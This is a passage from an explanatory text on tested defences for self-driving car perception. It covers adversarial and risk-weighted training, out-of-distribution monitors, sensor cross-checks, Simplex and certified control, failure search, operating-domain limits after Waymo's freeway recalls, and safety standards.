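Results can differ between cities and between types of crash. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Overall, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but in Austin they had more. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84 percent fewer injury crashes, but they run through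 June 2026 and leave out crashes that only damaged property.

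## Defences supported by tests instead of proofs

Waymo's cars carry passengers although no theorem bounds how often their cameras and lidar will mislead them. They depend on empirical defences, which are protective measures supported by tests and operating records. Engineers use these where the guarantees described so far run out:

| Condition without a useful bound | Usual defence |
|---|---|
| An attacker chooses the input | Adversarial training |
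| A few perception errors do most of the harm | Risk-weighted training |
| Conditions of use differ from the samples | Monitors for unfamiliar inputs |
| One sensor fails or receives false signals | Consistency checks between sensors |
| Nobody can verify the main controller | A simple controller or checker that can overrule it |
| Failures are too rare for random tests | Simulated search for failures |
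| The car is known to handle some scenes badly | Limits on where and when it drives |

### Training on the most harmful inputs

Ordinary training lowers a network's average error on its training images. Adversarial training lowers the error on versions of those images that have been altered to do the most damage. For network weights w, images z and true values y, the aim is to

minimise over w the average of max { loss(w, z + d, y) : ‖d‖ ≤ r }

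For each batch of training images, the software uses the network's gradient to search for the change, no larger than r, that raises the error most. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images. With ten search steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times as long, but the finished network runs as fast as before. The search may miss the most harmful change, so unlike randomised smoothing, the method doesn't guarantee a radius within which the output stays the same.

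*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several defences on openpilot, a driver-assistance system that people install in ordinary cars. Openpilot's network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead from camera images. The researchers altered the part of the image showing that vehicle in recorded driving videos. The table gives the average error in the estimated distance, in metres. A positive error makes the vehicle seem further away than it is, and a negative error makes it seem closer.

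| Defence | Strongest attack, 0–20 m | Strongest attack, 60–80 m | Random noise, 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.49 | 0.14 |
| Adversarial training on a mix of attacks | 5.84 | 1.47 | −43.04 |
| Median blurring | 25.57 | 2.20 | −1.89 |
| Random resizing, padding and noise | 5.04 | −21.25 | −24.18 |
| Repair with a diffusion model | 4.98 | −3.77 | −5.27 |

Adversarial training removed most of the error at close range, where the attack was most dangerous. But under mild random noise, which had barely affected the original network, the retrained one placed distant vehicles 43 metres too close on average. A car that relied on it might brake hard for no reason. Repairing each image with a diffusion model had no side effect that large, but it took one to two seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 30 to 60 metres.

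Training against one attack can also weaken a network against another. Chen and colleagues retrained a stop-sign detector on printable changes to the sign. The retrained detector scored 41 out of 100 under a simple gradient-based attack, compared with 73 for the undefended detector. They took their test images from the same set of attacked images as their training images, so the results do not cover an attacker who studies the retrained network and computes a new attack.

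### Training against the errors that matter

Ordinary training also penalizes errors of the same size equally, regardless of their effect on the closed loop. But at the edge of its lane, the lane car can tolerate a much larger overestimate of its offset than an underestimate.

Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, add this difference to the training objective:

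loss = ordinary loss + λ·ρ(s, e)

Here ρ(s, e) is the risk of making perception error e in state s, and λ sets its weight. Computing the risk involves assuming a distribution for later perception errors, working out the future costs that could follow, and averaging a chosen fraction of those costs, starting from the highest. The fraction can range from all of the costs, which gives the ordinary average, to only the very highest.

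The same function shows where to collect more images. Corso and colleagues sample states in proportion to

max over e of ρ(s, e) − ρ(s, 0)

which is the extra risk that the worst error causes in that state. A state from which the machine will fail even with perfect perception gets little weight, because better images would not help there.

They tested both ideas on a simulated pendulum that a controller balances using noisy camera images. With 10,000 training images, the risk term raised the average time to failure from 234 to 492 steps, out of a maximum of 500. With only 50 images, the average was 152 steps when they drew the images evenly over all states, but every run lasted the full 500 steps when they drew them by risk. They repeated the experiment five times with 100 runs each, so by the zero-failure bound, each network trained on images drawn by risk has a failure probability of at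 most 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

In a more realistic simulation, a camera on an aircraft detected other aircraft and a controller ordered climbs or descents to avoid them. Risk-driven design cut the collision risk by up to 37 percent compared with ordinary training. The method needs a fixed controller and a model of how the plant moves. If the controller changes, so does the risk of each error, and the engineer has to retrain the network.

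### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Neither kind of training prepares a network for conditions left out of its training. A monitor scores how unfamiliar each new image is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction can set this threshold. If the threshold is the 990th smallest score among 999 familiar calibration images, the monitor raises a false alarm on at most one percent of new familiar images, on average over calibration sets.

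That bound covers only false alarms. At 10 frames per second, a one percent false alarm rate still produces 360 false alarms an hour. Waiting for five alarms in a row would remove many of them but delay the response by about half a second, or 15 metres at 30 metres per second.

A lower bound on the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor catches is harder to establish. The total variation distance ρ between the old and new conditions gives an upper bound, because the probability of an alarm can rise by at most ρ. If ρ is 0.1 and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, a monitor that judges each image separately can raise an alarm on at most 11 percent of images in the new conditions.

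In *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, Prashant and Easwaran try to obtain a PAC guarantee for missed detections. They use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, to reduce each image to a short list of numbers. They then use conformal prediction to find the region where the lists for familiar images fall. Next, they draw N random lists from the autoencoder's model of familiar images and count the number r that fall outside the region. They compute the bound from the same binomial condition as in the test of a fixed controller that tolerates r failures.

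Prashant and Easwaran present the resulting ε as a limit on how often the monitor mistakes an unfamiliar image for a familiar one. But every sample represents familiar images, so the count directly measures only how often the monitor rejects those. The rate of mistakes on unfamiliar images depends on the distribution of those images, which Prashant and Easwaran consider infeasible to learn. They also point out that a monitor could avoid all such mistakes by rejecting every image.

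Monitors for attacks have a similar gap. *AD²* (2026) presents a detector for attacks that inject false signals into a car's cameras. In closed-loop driving simulations, interfering with only some of the frames degraded the driving significantly, and the detector recognised the interference effectively. However, the simulated attackers did not know about the detector. The paper also suggests switching to a backup controller after an alarm, but does not settle how the car should respond.

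### Comparing one sensor with another

A second sensor can reveal errors even when the camera images look familiar. Suppose a camera and a lidar both estimate the lane offset, and each is accurate to 0.1 metres when it works properly. Their estimates then differ by at most 0.2 metres, so a larger difference triggers an alarm. If only one sensor is faulty and there is no alarm, its error is at most 0.3 metres. A car that steers by the average of the two estimates then has an error of at most 0.2 metres, which is the most the lane controller tolerates.

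This guarantee is pointwise and covers an attacker who can feed any signal to one of the sensors. It fails if the attacker can shift both estimates the same way, or if fog pushes the healthy sensor's error above 0.1 metres. An alarm does not show which sensor is faulty, so the car needs a third sensor or a safe way to stop.

In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues built a check of this kind for a known weakness of cameras. Bright bands of sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like lane markings, which is apparently why some cars have swerved towards barriers. The check tests whether the lidar points on each supposed marking are on the ground. To try it on a one-tenth-scale car, the researchers laid one strip of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform, so that the two looked like a normal lane to the camera. The check correctly rejected them. However, it depends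 on a separate program to locate the ground, and that program was unreliable on steep or uneven roads.

Cars can also compare data with each other, but this gives an attacker another way to interfere with them. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) reports an attack on such systems that remained effective against several defences, even when the attacker did not know how those defences worked.

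### Sign memory in production cars

A car can also compare what it sees now with what it saw earlier. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, came across the effect of this when they tested published attacks meant to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from the recognition systems of four production car models. The attacks failed in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The average success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with 51.6 percent in the original papers, which had mostly tested academic networks.

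One likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign once they detect it and keep it until the car has passed. To hide the sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. If there are 20 such moments and an attack has an independent 90 percent chance of success at each, it hides the sign only 12 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues calculate that some attacks with success rates of 50 to 90 percent by the usual measure fall to 6.6 percent or less once this storage is included, even if the attacker has full access to the network.

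The same memory makes it easier to plant a false sign, because a single detection is enough. If the attack has a 10 percent chance of success at each of the 20 moments, the false sign gets into memory 88 percent of the time. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested printed images that recognition software mistakes for signs. In outdoor tests, the software made this mistake in 83 percent of video frames, and the paper gives an expected success rate of 100 percent against a system with sign memory, even at night.

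The two successes in 30 combinations are also not an estimate of a failure probability, because the combinations were not chosen at random and the attackers designed their images using publicly available networks, without inside knowledge of the cars. In the two combinations that worked, the attack succeeded every time.

### A simple controller that can take over

A car's main controller may be too complex to verify, especially if it contains neural networks. The Simplex architecture adds a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a switch between the two. Chow and colleagues cite the Boeing 777, which has a complex main flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's control laws. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the 747's limits.

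The designer first identifies the recovery region, the states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The switch then overrules the main controller before it can take the system out of that region. For the lane car, the simple controller is u = −0.5·x, and its recovery region is every offset up to one metre. The switch accepts a proposed correction u only if

|a·x + u| ≤ 1 for every a between 0.8 and 1.4

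At an offset of 0.5 metres, it therefore accepts any correction between −1.4 and 0.3 metres. The car stays in its lane whatever the main controller outputs, even if the output is random. The guarantee doesn't rely on sampling, so it has neither an ε nor a δ.

The proof requires the switch to have the correct offset. If the estimated offset may be wrong by up to 0.2 metres, a reading of 0.5 metres could mean a true offset anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 metres, and the accepted range shrinks to between −1.24 and 0.02 metres. If the error can be larger than 0.2 metres, the simple controller can no longer guarantee safety. Simplex therefore makes it safe to use an unverified controller, but it still depends on verified perception.

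Chow and colleagues argue that giving the switch its own simple perception system does not solve the problem either. They want a monitor to be small enough to verify, to intervene only in real danger, and to prevent collisions across a wide range of conditions. Automatic emergency braking is simple but may brake too late. A monitor that uses the car's full perception system can do better but is too complex to verify. In snow, a simple lidar monitor would either brake for snowflakes or overlook a motorcycle.

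Certified control instead gives the difficult work to the main controller and only the checking to the monitor. With each proposed action, the controller submits a certificate containing sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe. The sensors sign their data cryptographically, so the controller can choose among the readings but cannot invent any. To show that the lane ahead is clear, it submits lidar points from beyond the stopping distance. The monitor checks that these points cover the lane without large gaps, because an obstacle would block some of the beams and leave a gap.

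The permitted gap determines how small an obstacle the check can rule out. With the gap that Chow and colleagues used, a valid certificate rules out any obstacle at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres, or at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance for 70 miles per hour. At that distance, the check can rule out a car but not a motorcycle. The lidar monitor has 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the controller that prepares the certificates.

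The monitor let the small car drive through falling confetti that stood in for snow. The researchers then altered the controller so that it misclassified thin plastic cables, which represented branches, as snow. The monitor detected the gaps and stopped the car.

They also wrote a monitor for lane markings, which checks that the proposed lines are parallel, correctly spaced and visible in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, it caught several real errors, all of which openpilot corrected by itself within seconds. It also rejected correct lines when the paint had faded or other cars hid them. It took 0.18 seconds per image, which was too slow for a production car.

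The test evidence is thin, since Chow and colleagues report demonstrations instead of failure rates. The reasoning behind the design is stronger, because an error in the perception software cannot by itself produce a valid lidar certificate for a blocked lane. The defence still depends on correct sensor readings, because a signature protects the data only on the way to the monitor and does not show that the light reaching the lidar came from a real surface.

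### Searching simulations for failures

Random tests rarely produce the failures that would show whether such a backup works. A search instead uses the result of each simulation to choose the next one. For example, the earlier attack on the lane car needs 15 perception errors in the same direction, which rarely happens at random. A search can start from any run, reverse one error at a time and keep each reversal that leaves the car further to the right. It finds the failure within 16 simulations.

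Adaptive stress testing applies this idea to larger systems. It uses reinforcement learning to choose disturbances, such as sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles. The learning algorithm is rewarded for causing a failure and penalised for each unlikely disturbance. This produces a plausible sequence of events leading to a failure, which engineers can study to repair the system.

A failure found in this way proves that the simulated system can fail. If the search finds none, failures may still exist unless the search was exhaustive, which is feasible only for small systems. Like splitting, the search also needs a measure of how close each run is to failing, so it can miss failures that come without warning.

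The engineer also can't use the simulations to estimate a failure probability, because the search avoids ordinary cases by design. The engineer can use the search to find and repair as many failures as possible, then freeze the software and run the zero-failure test on fresh random cases.

### Limits on where and when a car may drive

If engineers know that a car handles certain conditions badly and cannot yet fix the fault, they can keep the car out of those conditions. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive. In California, the domain is part of a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the DMV approved an expansion of the company's domain on 21 November 2025.

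A PAC guarantee largely survives a restriction. Suppose a car fails in at most a fraction ε of drives, and a new limit removes a fraction p of those drives. Even if every failure was among the drives that remain, the failure probability is now at most

ε / (1 − p)

With ε = 0.01 and p = 0.2, the bound rises only from 1 to 1.25 percent, without any new tests. But if an expansion means that a fifth of the drives are of a new, untested kind, the bound rises to 20.8 percent, because the car might fail in all of the new drives.

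Waymo has repeatedly had to restrict its cars' operating domain because of closed freeway lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes six events in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and made cars slow down when they might be in one.

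The problem came back, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In one case, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets. It has reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. At the end of November, it was still working on a repair for the 4,488 vehicles in the recall.

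These events violate the assumption of independent samples. All the cars run similar software, so a closure that misleads one is likely to mislead the next. The seven cars on 18 May are therefore closer to one sample than to seven. The published counts also do not show whether the June update helped, because they do not include the number of freeway miles driven or closures encountered.

A monitor for unfamiliar images might not have prevented the events either. Cones and closed lanes are common on American roads, so the images may not have looked unfamiliar. According to NHTSA's report, the events in May could have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the second case, the software could have perceived the scene correctly.

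The restriction works because maps reliably show which roads are freeways, but they don't reliably show which lanes are closed on a given night, so Waymo had to give up all freeway driving to avoid the small part of it near closed lanes. The remaining trips may also differ from earlier ones, since cars that avoid freeways have to take longer routes through the city, and the bound above does not account for that change.

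Waymo responded to flooding in the same way. Its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Until a full repair was ready, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps.

### Safety cases and standards

A manufacturer has to combine these different kinds of evidence to decide whether a car is safe enough to drive. The usual tool is a safety case, a structured argument that links a main claim to narrower claims, and each of those to evidence. Chow and colleagues compare it to the way engineers justify confidence in a skyscraper, by analysing its design and the forces on it rather than testing whether it will fall down. A British government standard requires safety cases for critical systems such as nuclear power plants.

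For the lane car, the main claim might be that it stays in its lane on mapped city roads in daylight. The argument could rest on four narrower claims:

- The controller keeps the car in its lane if perception errors stay below 0.2 metres, which the engineer can prove.
- Errors exceed 0.2 metres in at most one percent of journeys, which has a PAC guarantee.
- The monitor detects a dirty lens, which rests on a set of tests.
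- The car never leaves the mapped area, which rests on the design of the route planner and its operating record.

If all four defences had a bound on their failure probability, the union bound would combine those bounds into one. The last two have none, so experts must judge whether the evidence is good enough. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that expert judgement lacks the scientific basis of statistical testing. They argue that it compensates by using knowledge of how the system works and by focusing on the system's weakest points, which random tests do not target.

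Three documents set out what such an argument should contain. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is an American standard for autonomous products. It requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, but it sets no maximum failure rate and prescribes no particular test. It also calls for the manufacturer to track post-release indicators that would reveal a false claim in the safety case.

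ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but misreads a scene. It does not cover deliberate attacks. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover the unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. Closed freeway lanes were a known hazard for Waymo by April 2026, and the October events showed that the June update had not removed it.

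ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies similar principles to the machine-learning parts of a vehicle. It covers choosing training data, setting safety requirements for a network, testing the network and monitoring it in use. It is a publicly available specification, a preliminary document that ISO can later turn into a full standard.

### False assumptions and broken defences

Researchers disagree about how much weight tested defences deserve compared with proofs. One argument for testing is that a theorem guarantees nothing when its assumptions are false. The planner of Leeman and colleagues came with a proof, yet its simulated car still violated constraints in some drives. A certified radius covers tiny changes to every pixel, while real attackers use stickers and projected light. Sign memory has no supporting theorem, but it probably helped four production cars withstand most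 of the attacks that researchers tried on them. An engineer with limited time may well prevent more accidents with such measures than by extending a proof whose assumptions do not hold on the road.

One argument for proofs is that tested defences have often failed. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) reports that several defences seemed to work only because they disrupted the gradients that attackers used, and that they failed once researchers adapted the attack. Testing new defences against a standard set of strong attacks has since become an unwritten rule. Fixes for accidental failures can also fail. US regulators are investigating whether a Waymo update failed to stop the company's cars from passing stopped school buses, because most of the violations came after Waymo deployed it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving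 Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Even a test with a well-informed attacker can be hard to interpret. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) describes a system that moves to view a suspicious scene from several angles. Attackers who knew the full design defeated it over four steps but could not extend the attack to sixteen. They used a single graphics card, so it is unclear whether the longer sequence is safer or just needs more computing power to attack.

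Tests can also give a proven bound on failures that occur by chance. The zero-failure test does this for any frozen system, whatever defences it contains. Random tests give no such bound against an attacker. A proof does end the cycle of attack and repair, but only for the attacks it covers, and attackers can switch to others.

Much therefore depends on whether the car can check the assumptions while driving. The lidar certificate checks them for the gaps between beams, and comparing two sensors checks them as long as one of the sensors is sound. Most camera-based proofs assume a limit on the perception error, but a car cannot check that limit on the road without a better sensor.
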